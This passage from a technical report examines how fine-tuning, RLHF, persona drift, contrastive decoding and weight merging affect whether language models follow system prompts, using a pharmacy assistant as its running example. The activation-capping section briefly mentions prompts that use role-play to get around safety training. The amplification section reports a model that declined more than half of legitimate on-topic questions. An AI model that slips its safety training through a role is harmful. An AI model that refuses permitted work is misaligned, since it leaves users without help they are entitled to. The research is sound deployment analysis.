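| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability had fallen to 27% after only 48 of roughly 1,400 training steps. The system prompt in the training examples was only a request to answer as the model normally would, and no example contained an instruction to ignore a principle. The steering prompt was much more forceful and gave the principle priority over every other consideration. The result was almost the same on questions about work and family, which were not part of the training.

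Llama lost much less when it answered in its own words. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested pole and 4 is neutral. When the system prompt specified the pole opposed to the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. At one late checkpoint, the model picked the trained answer on almost every multiple-choice question regardless of the system prompt, yet its written answers still leaned towards the requested side. All the training was on multiple-choice questions, which may be why the damage was greatest there. The pharmacy's assistant writes prose, so the 0.9% probably overstates the pharmacy's likely loss.

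### How much training it takes

RLHF rewards preferred answers and penalises departure from the parent. If κ stands for one over the weight of that penalty, the ideal result for a given prompt is

new probability ∝ parent's probability × exp(κ × reward)

If one answer receives 0.1 more reward than another, training multiplies its odds over the other answer by exp(0.1κ), which is about 7 when κ is 20 and about 148 when κ is 50. A slight difference in reward can therefore lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. In the experiment, Llama's default answer matched the trained pole on 69% of questions at κ = 20 and on 90% at κ = 50.

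The preferences don't have to be unanimous either. When Dierking and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the default still reached 93% at the highest setting, compared with 92% with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, it reached 70%.

The DPO runs are the most useful for a deployer because they show that a model can have a strong default and still be steerable. GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the trained pole by default, at every setting. It remained steerable on more than 80% of questions at the gentlest setting, κ = 0.5, but on less than 25% at κ = 20. A pharmacy that tested only the default would miss this difference in steerability.

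The RLHF evidence is less consistent. In written answers, steerability fell as training went on, but the models trained with the mildest settings ended up among the least steerable. Many of the RLHF models also assigned little probability to either answer letter, so their multiple-choice scores are less reliable than those of the fine-tuned models.

### Failing to recognise the answer, or recognising it and not giving it

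When steering fails, the model may be unable to identify the answer the system prompt calls for, or it may be able to identify it but give the other one anyway. The recognition test separates these cases by asking the model to identify the matching answer. On most of the questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller set, the model identified the matching answer but did not give it when told to follow the principle.

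The researchers then trained the fine-tuned Llama models only on recognition questions, covering both poles. Steerability returned to 95%, while the trained default mostly remained, at 90%. Written answers also recovered, averaging 6.63 for following the requested pole, compared with 6.28 before any training.

This doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may simply have helped with the other. The explanation also fits poorly with a second experiment, which used survey questions that divide American political groups. Fine-tuning lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence that lost recognition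 caused the problem.

The remedy also had side effects. Afterwards, an average of 13% of written answers across the 12 models were unusable, and one model produced usable answers only 21% of the time. Another model largely lost its trained default.

A pharmacy could build similar exercises from its own rules by showing the model a rule and two replies, and asking which reply obeys the rule. The exercise would also help diagnose a model that breaks the rule. It is unknown whether it would make a model obey a ban on stating doses again, because choices between cultural values are only a proxy for a persona, which also has an identity, a tone and a scope.

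The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas most domain data is more varied. Still, a set of pharmacists' replies could easily be one-sided on a single point, such as always giving the dose. Ordinary instruction training may have a milder form of this effect. Sorensen and colleagues, whom the study cites, found that released instruct models were less steerable than their base models on a wide range of tasks.

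### Small models and familiar tasks

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested defaults that come from a developer's own training. They gave Qwen3.5 instruct models the same questions with an ordinary instruction and with a contrary one, which told the model to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the correct number. The table covers only questions that a model got right under the ordinary instruction, and gives the percentage on which it gave that same right answer when told not to:

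| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Sentiment | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 95.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 89.8 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 29.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 2.7 | 17.7 |

The two smallest models nearly always did the familiar reading task, regardless of the instruction. Their arithmetic figures mean little because each solved fewer than 20 of the problems in the first place. Larger models did much better, though in arithmetic the 27-billion-parameter model reverted to the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

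Wording made a large difference in the middle of the range. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the contrary instruction 57.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings.

The instruction came in the same message as the question, so these tests don't measure whether the models follow a system prompt. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so some failures may reflect the difficulty of finding an answer and reversing it in one step. Even so, a deployer that picks a very small model to save money should expect it to have strong defaults before any domain training.

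### Changes in personality that nobody intended

Fine-tuning can shift a model's default personality even when the data has nothing to do with personality. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on harmless material, including school mathematics and legal questions, and then tested the models with questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

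For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the shifts were mostly within the margin of error until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. At that scale, plain supervised fine-tuning increased agreement with the traits the most. Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the parent produced no measurable change, and neither did ORPO, which adds a term favouring good replies over bad ones to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Some of the bad replies were unsafe, so ORPO had safety examples that plain fine-tuning lacked. Those examples can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also used pairs of good and bad replies, and its models drifted.

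The pharmacy could easily train at this scale. If it had 20,000 replies of 100 tokens each, a single pass would cover 2 million tokens. But the test measures which traits a model shows when it has no assigned role. It doesn't measure whether the model would still be modest and patient if the system prompt told it to be, so it is evidence that the default changed, not that the model became less steerable.

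### Drift during a conversation

A model can also return to its default as a conversation goes on, as happened with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' fictional characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a corresponding change inside three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers used system prompts to give each model 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged its activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the ordinary assistant's end, while roles such as bard and ghost lie near the other.

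Next, another model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The conversations had no system prompt, so the models were drifting from that default and not from an assigned persona.

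The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, so the number of turns was not the main cause of the drift. Attention decay, the usual explanation for persona drift, would predict a steadier decline as the conversation gets longer. A pharmacy's assistant might therefore change abruptly when a customer becomes distressed, even early in a conversation.

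When a user asked Qwen3-32B where it came from, it answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, even though its system prompt assigned it the role of an economist. Lu and colleagues found that models typically keep their AI identity like this in roles close to the ordinary assistant, and a pharmacy adviser is probably such a role.

In another conversation, the user's first message gave Qwen the role of a broker of inside information. Later requests for explanations and practical advice moved it back towards its default persona. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had answered earlier unethical questions every time. That shift is good for safety, but a pharmacy's customers mostly want explanations and practical advice, so it could also weaken a legitimate persona.

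The researchers also developed a way to limit drift, called activation capping. At several layers, the software changes the model's activations h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is a unit vector along the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3 along the axis. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. For prompts that used a role to get around safety training, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks, including IFEval.

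Capping keeps the model close to its default assistant persona, so it may help a pharmacy whose persona is similar. It would probably weaken a persona meant to be very different.

### Training the persona into the weights

A deployer that needs only one persona can train the model to adopt it by default. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) did this with personas of real judges, school board members and councillors. They fine-tuned three large open-weight models on transcripts of public meetings, then had the models simulate further meetings. For comparison, they gave the original models only a system prompt with a description of the speaker and examples of their speech.

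A classifier trained on the real transcripts then guessed who was speaking in each simulated turn. The last two columns show how its accuracy changed, in points, from the first tenth of a meeting to the last:

| Model | Accuracy, prompt only | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Change, prompt only | Change, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 23% | −18 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 28% | −4 | −9 |
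| Qwen2.5-72B | 15% | 31% | −10 | +10 |

Fine-tuning made the speakers easier to recognise in all three models. It also prevented most or all of the decline in two of them, but not in Llama.

The evidence on stability is weaker if any change counts as drift. Merrill and Srivastava also measured whether a turn was plausible for its speaker, and repeated the experiment with labels describing each remark's function. Across all 12 comparisons of averages, the fine-tuned speakers changed less than the prompted ones in four, more in six and equally in two. In four of those six, however, they came to sound more like the real person. The simulations also kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, so they didn't test whether a persona lasts through a very long conversation.

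Removing the speaker's description from the system prompt hurt the original models badly and the fine-tuned ones much less. This is useful if the persona never changes, but it also means the system prompt has less influence. If a pharmacy trained its persona into the weights and later rewrote its rules, the model might keep following the old ones. It would be safer to train in only what is permanent, such as the use of plain English, and leave changeable rules to the system prompt, with training examples in which those rules vary.

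### Amplifying the system prompt

A deployer that can't retrain its model can strengthen the system prompt while the model runs. The method in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, a form of contrastive decoding, runs the model twice for every token, once with the deployer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then combines the two sets of logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token:

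z = z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def)

The scores with the deployer's prompt are z_sys, those with the default prompt are z_def, and α sets how much to exaggerate the difference. At α = 0, the model runs normally. Mu and colleagues tried a similar method, classifier-free guidance, but compared scores with the system prompt to scores without one.

Suppose a customer asks about a dose, and the model's next word will begin either a referral to the pharmacist or a dose. The chance of a referral is 10% with the default prompt and 40% with the pharmacy's prompt, so the pharmacy's prompt multiplies the odds of a referral by six. Setting α to 1 multiplies the odds by six again, which raises the chance to 80%, and setting α to 2 raises it to 96%.

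The method roughly doubles the computation for each reply. It can also make a model too strict, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are percentages:

| α | Format instructions met | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions declined | Trick questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8 | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 80.3 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |

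At α = 2, the model declined most off-topic questions but also more than half of the on-topic ones. Replacing the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, in which an assistant answers everything regardless of its role, largely solved this. With that prompt and α = 3, Llama accepted 96.2% of on-topic questions and declined 62.8% of off-topic ones, but it declined only 4.8% of the trick questions. The same change made Qwen2.5-7B decline fewer off-topic questions than it did with no amplification, so deployers need to test it on their own model.

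Gains on format instructions were smaller, averaging 3.1 points over five models at α = 1. The largest effects were on personas that oppose a model's training. Qwen2.5-14B, told to act as a student who struggles with mathematics, still got 91% of problems right. At α = 2 it got 11% right, but its score as a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. The researchers suggest starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

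All five were ordinary instruct models, and the method may have less effect on a specialised model because it only multiplies the difference the system prompt makes to the scores. If fine-tuning has removed that difference, z_sys equals z_def and no value of α will restore the persona.

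## What merging keeps and what it loses

Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic. It needs little or no training data and can take about a minute for a 7-billion-parameter model, so it is a quick way to try to repair a domain model that has stopped following instructions. If the pharmacy's medical model answers drug questions well but exceeds word limits, the pharmacy could merge it with the original instruct model to try to get the strengths of both. The result depends on the merging method and on which model the medical one started from. Some merged models have kept their IFEval scores, but one scored more than 40 points below the instruction-following model used in the merge. This is only indirect evidence about system prompts, because IFEval puts its format instructions in the user's message.

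### Five ways to combine weights

Merging works best when the models share an ancestor, because a weight in one model then has roughly the same function as the corresponding weight in another. Let W₀ be the ancestor's weights and W₁ and W₂ the weights of two models trained from it. Their task vectors, the changes training made to the weights, are τ₁ = W₁ − W₀ and τ₂ = W₂ − W₀.

Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the two models:

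W = aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂ = W₀ + aτ₁ + (1 − a)τ₂

Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, and a change that only one model made shrinks to that model's share of the average.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the weights from shrinking in overall size:

W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] W₂

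Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets how far to move from the first to the second. Two models with a recent common ancestor usually have nearly parallel weights. Even at an angle of 10 degrees, a halfway merge multiplies each model's weights by 0.502, compared with 0.5 for an average. SLERP therefore treats conflicting changes almost exactly as averaging does.

Task arithmetic adds the changes to the ancestor:

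W = W₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

At λ = 1, opposite changes still offset each other, but a change that only one model made survives whole.

TIES is designed to resolve conflicts between task vectors before combining them. It first sets all but the largest changes in each vector to zero, for example keeping the top 20%. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and discards those whose sign is opposite to the total's, so the weaker side of a conflict is lost. Finally, it averages the changes that are left, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to W₀.

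DARE sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p, so that the expected change stays the same. The user then combines the resulting vectors by task arithmetic or TIES. With two models and p = 0.9, DARE keeps both models' changes to the same weight only 1% of the time, so few conflicts remain, but every change it keeps becomes ten times its original size.

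Suppose training changed one weight by +6 in the first model and −2 in the second, in some small unit, and changed another weight by +6 in the first model only. The methods would change the ancestor's weights as follows:

| Method | Changes of +6 and −2 | Changes of +6 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | +2 | +3 |
| SLERP, halfway | about +2 | about +3 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | +4 | +6 |
| TIES, λ = 1, both changes survive trimming | +6 | +6 |
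| DARE, p = 0.5, then task arithmetic | −4, 0, +8 or +12 | 0 or +12 |

When merging several models, users often set λ well below 1, because changes that the models share would otherwise add up to too much. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, point out that this also weakens changes that only one model made, an effect they call signal dilution. If λ is one over the number of models, task arithmetic becomes an average, and in a merge of three models such a change shrinks to a third. When they added one model's unshared changes to the ancestor at a third of their strength, the resulting model lacked much of the skill those changes had brought.

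### Which model the domain model started from

The most important question for the pharmacy is whether its supplier trained the medical model from the base model or the instruct model. If B is the base model and R is the instruction residual, the instruct model is B + R.

If the supplier started from the base, the medical model is B + D, where D is what it learned from medical text. An equal average with the instruct model gives

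½(B + R) + ½(B + D) = B + ½R + ½D

Averaging the two models equally halves both the instruction training (R) and the medical training (D). Changing the proportions keeps more of one but less of the other, so keeping 90% of R leaves 10% of D. Task arithmetic adds both in full to the base weights (B), giving B + R + D, the same sum that repaired Llama 3 after its training on news.

If the supplier started from the instruct model, the medical model is B + R + D′, and the equal average is

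½(B + R) + ½(B + R + D′) = B + R + ½D′

Averaging keeps all of R, because both models contain it, and halves D′, which includes the medical knowledge and any damage done while learning it. If training on pharmacists' replies gave the model a habit of stating doses, the merge halves both that change and the change that taught the model about ibuprofen. This is the same as running a LoRA adapter at half strength.

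Task arithmetic can go wrong in this second case. Measured from the base, both task vectors contain R, so their sum counts it twice:

| Medical model | Equal average with the instruct model | Task arithmetic from the base, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B + D | B + ½R + ½D | B + R + D |
| B + R + D′ | B + R + ½D′ | B + 2R + D′ |

To avoid this, the pharmacy should measure the medical model's changes from the instruct model.

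Some suppliers start from the base model and do their own instruction training, so their models contain a different residual, S. Averaging such a model with the developer's instruct model gives B + ½R + ½S + ½D. The merged model combines half of each of two ways of answering, which may have been learned with different chat templates.

### Why behaviour need not follow the arithmetic

A model that keeps half of the instruction residual, R, may keep less than half of its obedience to the system prompt. Suppose the pharmacy's prompt forbids giving doses, and the base model refers the customer to the pharmacist in 1% of replies and the instruct model in 90%. Even if half of R moved the log-odds exactly halfway from the base model's value to the instruct model's, the chance of a referral would be only 23%.

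Log-odds don't respond that neatly either. Each layer passes its output through non-linear functions and on to the next layer, so D changes the inputs that R works on. So even when R is present in full, it can fail to produce the behaviour it produced before.

In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) took eight image classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model, including one that reads house numbers. They kept all of that model's own changes and added the changes from the other seven. Accuracy on house numbers fell from 97.6% to 41.0%.

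Interference of this kind could make a merged model worse than the algebra suggests. But in one example with clinical models, the merged model was better than either of the two models it combined.

### Merging a medical model back with its parent

Merging a domain model with the model it was trained from is an established practice. In 2024, Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues at Arcee AI, a company that develops merging software, trained Llama 3 70B Instruct further on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They then merged the result with the original instruct model to recover general abilities.

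Corbeil, Dada and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) did the same for medicine in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*. They made five experts by training copies of Phi-3.5 mini, an instruct model with 3.8 billion parameters, on research articles, clinical documents, medical codes, guidelines and encyclopedia pages. They trained most of the experts first on generated exercises, such as summaries, and then on the exercises and documents together. None of this material was in chat format. They then merged each expert with the original Phi-3.5 mini by SLERP, choosing a proportion of 10%, 25% or 50% based on separate validation questions.

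They tested the expert trained on guidelines with and without this step. The scores are averages over 12 clinical tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini, unchanged | 36.5 |
| Guidelines expert, not merged back | 27.2 |
| Guidelines expert, merged back | 39.2 |

If scores changed linearly with the weights, the merged model would have scored between 27.2 and 36.5. The most likely explanation is that the expert had learned useful medicine but lost some of its ability to answer as the tasks required, and that merging it partway back to its parent restored that ability without removing the knowledge. Medical coding showed a similar pattern. An expert trained with question-and-answer exercises did worse than Phi-3.5 mini on coding questions, but after a 50% merge it scored 62%, more than a third higher than Phi-3.5 mini.

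Corbeil and colleagues explain the benefit in much the same way, saying that the training degrades instruction-following and merging limits the loss. They don't report IFEval scores, so their evidence is the recovery on clinical tasks.

They then merged all five experts into one model, MediPhi. The merging method made little difference to the average score, which was 39.4 for task arithmetic and 39.3 for both TIES and BreadCrumbs. They chose BreadCrumbs, which improved on the original model in 11 of the 12 tasks, compared with nine for task arithmetic and seven for TIES.

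### Merging several specialists

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes the largest model among these studies, an open-weight model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere trained six experts, for code, safety, mathematics, other languages, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. It merged them by linear averaging, trained six new experts from the result and merged those too. Merging lowered scores by an average of 1.8% relative to the experts, with the largest drop in code, and most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's. SLERP and task vectors did not perform significantly better than linear averaging.

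The experts all started from one instruct model, so averaging them preserved its full instruction residual. That probably helped, but a deployer that merges downloaded models shouldn't expect to lose only 1.8%. Cohere could also change the experts themselves. It gave each one a little data from the other domains to keep them compatible, because it had found that even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' data could cause conflicts. It searched for good proportions by hand and tried merges that left out one expert at a time, to see which was harming the others. The pharmacy could run the same leave-one-out test on any set of models.

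After the merge, a short round of fine-tuning at a low learning rate raised many scores to the experts' level or above. The finished model scored 90.9% on IFEval, averaging the strict per-prompt and per-instruction scores. By then Cohere had trained it further on preferences, including for replies that follow every instruction, so the score doesn't measure the effect of merging.

Yuan and colleagues did measure IFEval before and after merging. They worked with agents, models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning for particular tasks. Three came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and specialised in coding, using tools and remembering long documents. Another three came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and specialised in mathematics, tools and web search. The table gives strict per-prompt scores in per cent:

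| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 53.23 | 51.20 |
| The three agents, separately | 53.60 to 58.75 | 46.58 to 49.35 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 53.23 | 49.72 |
| Merged by TIES | 55.64 | 46.21 |
| Merged by DARE and task arithmetic | 53.05 | 41.04 |
| Merged by DARE and TIES | 52.31 | 39.56 |

None of the merges changed Qwen's score by more than the test's margin of error. With Llama, task arithmetic did little harm, but DARE with TIES lowered the number of prompts passed from 277 to 214 out of 541. Both DARE merges of Llama scored well below the worst of the three agents that went into them.

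All of these agents started from an instruct model, which should be the safer case. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small models have less redundancy and so tolerate merging less well. They also argue that random deletion works better when changes are spread thinly and are redundant, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning tends to make fewer changes that each matter more. Training changed only 3.2% of the Qwen coding agent's weights, for example. Enlarging the surviving changes may also contribute, since the researchers tried values of p up to 0.9.

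The Llama result for TIES calls for some caution because its loose score (45.84%) is lower than its strict score (46.21%), which can't happen if both come from the same replies.

Their own method, RAM, averages the changes that several agents share and keeps unshared changes at full strength. It beat the other methods on the agents' own tasks, averaging 64.82 against 58.28 for task arithmetic. On IFEval, it left Qwen's score unchanged and lowered Llama's to 47.87%, slightly more than task arithmetic did. A merging method that better preserves specialist skills therefore isn't necessarily better at preserving instruction following.

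### A collapse and its repair

Ramesh and colleagues merged five experts made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for instruction-following, code, mathematics, safety and other languages. They did the same with five made from Gemma-2-9B. They also adapted the experts before merging to make them more compatible, and compared the results. These are the IFEval scores:

| Model | Llama, as released | Llama, adapted | Gemma, as released | Gemma, adapted |
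|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 48.8 | 55.1 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| TIES | 44.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 65.1 |
| AdaMerging | 18.1 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 63.9 |

The instruction-following experts scored 60.8 for Llama and 62.1 for Gemma on their own, and every merge of the unadapted experts in the table scored lower.

AdaMerging had the worst result, 18.1. It chooses how much of each expert's change to keep in each layer so that the merged model's predictions are as confident as possible. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this reinforces errors, because a model can be very confident in a reply that ignores its instructions. The collapse was easy to miss on other tests because the same merged model scored 84.0 in mathematics and 90.3 in safety, both higher than the experts in those subjects.

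The adaptation trains each expert briefly before the merge, with a loss that has two parts:

L = (distance from the original expert on its own prompts) + λ × (distance from the shared ancestor on the other experts' prompts)

Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. The medical expert, for example, would keep answering medical questions as it does now but learn to answer everything else as its parent did. After the other seven classifiers were trained this way, adding their changes to the house-number reader lowered its accuracy only to 94.9%.

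AdaMerging's adaptation also helped the merged model pass more of the same IFEval prompts that the Llama instruction-following expert had passed. The merged model passed 25.7% of those prompts without adaptation and 78.7% with it.

These gains would probably be smaller on new prompts, because the adaptation used the test prompts, though without reference answers. In the image experiments, adapting on separate data worked almost as well, with an average accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 88.7% when adapting on the test images and 85.4% without adaptation. Nobody has checked whether this holds for IFEval. The comparison also leaves out the original instruct models' scores, so it doesn't show how far the merged models fell below them.

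A pharmacy could use the same loss to keep its medical expert following system prompts. It would include conversations with varied system prompts among the "other" prompts, so that the expert learned to respond to them as its parent does. Ramesh and colleagues didn't try this, and it would help only if the parent already followed those system prompts.

### Adding obedience to a reasoning model

Merging can also add instruction-following to a model that never had much of it. Reasoning models often solve a problem and then ignore the format the user asked for. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B passed 55.45% of IFEval prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruct model, passed 70.43%. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN-Merging*, merged the instruct model into the reasoning model in several ways:

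| Method | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, unchanged | 55.45 | 64.75 |
| SLERP | 58.96 | 63.82 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.44 | 64.22 |
| RAIN-Merging | 63.22 | 68.75 |

The two models come from slightly different base models, since DeepSeek made its model from a math version of the Qwen base. Merging can evidently work despite some mismatch between the base models.

After Huang and colleagues merged the two task vectors with plain task arithmetic, 6.4% of replies to IFEval prompts lacked the special token that ends the chain of thought. This happened even though the main directions of the two vectors were nearly at right angles before merging, with similarities below 0.1. Two task vectors can point in different directions and still both affect the network's output when it has to produce that token.

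The assistant's software uses the token to separate the reasoning from the answer. Without it, the pharmacy's customer might see the whole chain of thought, including a dose that the model considered and rejected.

RAIN-Merging prevents this by removing the part of the instruct model's changes that acts at those tokens. If h is the input to a layer at such a token and Δ is the change to that layer's weights, the corrected change is

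Δ* = Δ − (Δh)hᵀ / (hᵀh)

Multiplying Δ* by h gives Δh − Δh = 0, so the merge no longer changes the layer's output for that input. The correction does not change how the merge affects inputs at right angles to h. The method applies the same correction to many inputs at once, taken from 150 worked reasoning examples, and afterward every reply contained the token. A further step strengthens the changes in parts of the network that attend to the instructions while writing the text those instructions govern.

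The number of IFEval prompts passed rose from 300 to 342 partly because Huang and colleagues tuned that further step with 365 examples built from IFEval itself. The gains on two other instruction-following tests, InfoBench and ComplexBench, were about three points each. Task arithmetic used no such examples and still reached 327 prompts, so merging itself seems to help. With 32-billion-parameter models, RAIN-Merging raised the IFEval score by only 0.74 points, but there the reasoning model had started just two points below the instruct model.

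Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.43% in this study but 53.23% in the study on merging agents. Loose scoring can't explain the gap, because the model reached only 58.96% there even on the loose per-prompt measure. Yuan and colleagues used the same evaluation harness as Jindal and colleagues, so their tests may also have lacked the chat template. If so, a deployed assistant could lose more or less than these results suggest.

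### System prompts after merging

None of these five studies compares how well a model follows a system prompt before and after merging, though two used system prompts with merged models.

Cohere trained Command A to follow two safety modes, which a business selects in the system prompt. The contextual mode allows factual discussion of sensitive topics such as violence, while the strict mode forbids both those topics and profanity. For each mode, Cohere tested the finished model on requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. In both modes, no rival model in the comparison did better on one set without doing worse on the other. A merged model can therefore follow content limits set in its system prompt. But one of the six experts specialised in safety, and Cohere trained the model further after merging, so this is weak evidence about a merge that gets no such training.

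Several of the clinical tests for MediPhi also had system prompts. One tells the model to find the sentence with a medical error and return only its number, or −1 if there is no error. Phi-3.5 mini scored 14.8% on this test, and the guidelines expert scored 28.3% after it was merged back. Following the format better or knowing more medicine might each explain part of the rise, but the score can't separate them because it measures only whether the number is right. The prompts also included two worked examples, which would have helped any model with the format.

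The pharmacy therefore has to run its own test, giving the same system prompts and customer messages to the instruct parent, the medical model and the merge. All three need testing because a merge can be worse than every model that went into it, as the Llama agents were. Comparing them also shows which damage the merge caused and which was already in the medical model.

### Tokenisers, special tokens and templates

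Some merged models disobey system prompts because of mismatched tokens rather than conflicting skills. A tokeniser gives every token a number, and the model has a row of weights for each number. Merging combines rows with the same number, even if they belong to different tokens. If two suppliers each add a token to the same Qwen model, both tokens get the next free number. One might mark the name of a drug and the other the start of a tool call, in which case the merged row is a blend that represents neither token properly. The matrices have the same shape, so the merging program may give no warning. If the vocabularies differ in size, the program can't combine the matrices unless it matches rows by token instead of by number.

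Merging can damage special tokens even when the tokenisers match. A supplier that trains a base model on raw medical text never uses the tokens that open and close a turn, so their rows may barely change during that training. Averaging that model with an instruct model then mixes the instruct model's trained rows with untrained ones. This affects the tokens that separate the pharmacy's rules from the customer's question, and the one that ends the reply. If that closing token is weakened, the assistant may keep writing after its answer.

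Cohere had this problem with special tokens that only some of its experts used. Taking the rows for those tokens only from the experts that had trained them helped. Starting every expert from a model that had already learned all the tokens, then merging the rows as usual, worked much better. A deployer with finished models can't do that, but it can copy the rows for the turn markers unchanged from the instruct model and test whether the replies improve.

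The chat template is a text file, so it can't be combined arithmetically as weights can, and the merged model usually inherits one parent's template. If the parents learned different role markers, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B did, either template will be partly wrong for the merged model. A medical model trained only on raw text may have no template. An inherited template can also include a default system prompt, as Qwen2.5's does, and the merged model will receive that prompt whenever an application doesn't send its own.

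The pharmacy can check for most of these faults in a few minutes. It should format one short conversation, including a system prompt, with the merged model's tokeniser and template, then with the instruct parent's, and compare the two lists of token numbers. It should explain any difference before testing further. Matching lists don't prove that the weights behind the tokens are sound, so the pharmacy should also run a few dozen ordinary questions and count how many replies end with the closing token.

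## What released specialist models show

Most of the specialist models that a pharmacy could download were made in several steps. A developer may connect an image encoder, train on medical documents, fine-tune on questions and answers, and then merge the result with another model. If the finished model follows instructions badly, outsiders cannot tell which step caused the problem, but they can compare the model with its parent. In these comparisons, some medical models break format instructions that their parents followed almost perfectly, while others follow them as well as their parents did. Most of this evidence concerns format instructions given with the task, though one study put its instructions in the system prompt.

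### A test of medical formats

In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that general models they had fine-tuned on medical data often failed to follow the required format even when their medical answers were correct. They built MedIF-Bench to measure this. Each of its 900 samples pairs a medical task with a format instruction. The tasks include exam questions, radiology reports, prognoses and treatment choices, some based on records from SEER, a US cancer registry. One instruction asks for the answer on the first line, a confidence level on the second and a short justification on the third. Another asks for a JSON object with the model's reasoning and a set of scores for each possible cancer treatment. A program scores each reply 1 if it fully matches a text pattern and 0 otherwise, regardless of medical accuracy.

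The benchmark covers models that read images as well as text. In this table, each medical model follows the general model it was made from:

| Model | Tasks with images | Text-only tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.3 | 95.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 87.3 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Lingshu-32B | 61.7 | 99.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.4 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
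| ClinFusion-8B | 97.0 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85.1 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| ClinFusion-32B | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.9 |

Lingshu-7B lost 19 points overall. Lingshu-32B scored 82.6, higher than its parent's 79.3, although Yuan and colleagues also cite its score as a substantial loss. It did much worse than its parent on tasks with images and much better on text-only tasks, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. It scored 31% on radiology reports, down from the parent's 89%, and 100% on the SEER tasks, where the parent was oddly weak at 20%.

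Both Lingshu models scored about 62% on tasks with images, and both did worst on radiology reports. They may have learned one report format and kept using it when instructed to use another, though the test can't confirm that. Lingshu-7B lost about four points on text-only tasks, so a pharmacy's assistant that only reads text would be affected much less.

MedIF-Bench is also an easy test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, beat all three closed models in the comparison, including GPT-5.2, which scored 96.0. The instructions are emphatic and placed next to the task, and the published samples show the required layout. A low score is therefore a clear warning, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model will follow a less emphatic system prompt rule throughout a conversation.

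### ClinFusion's own result

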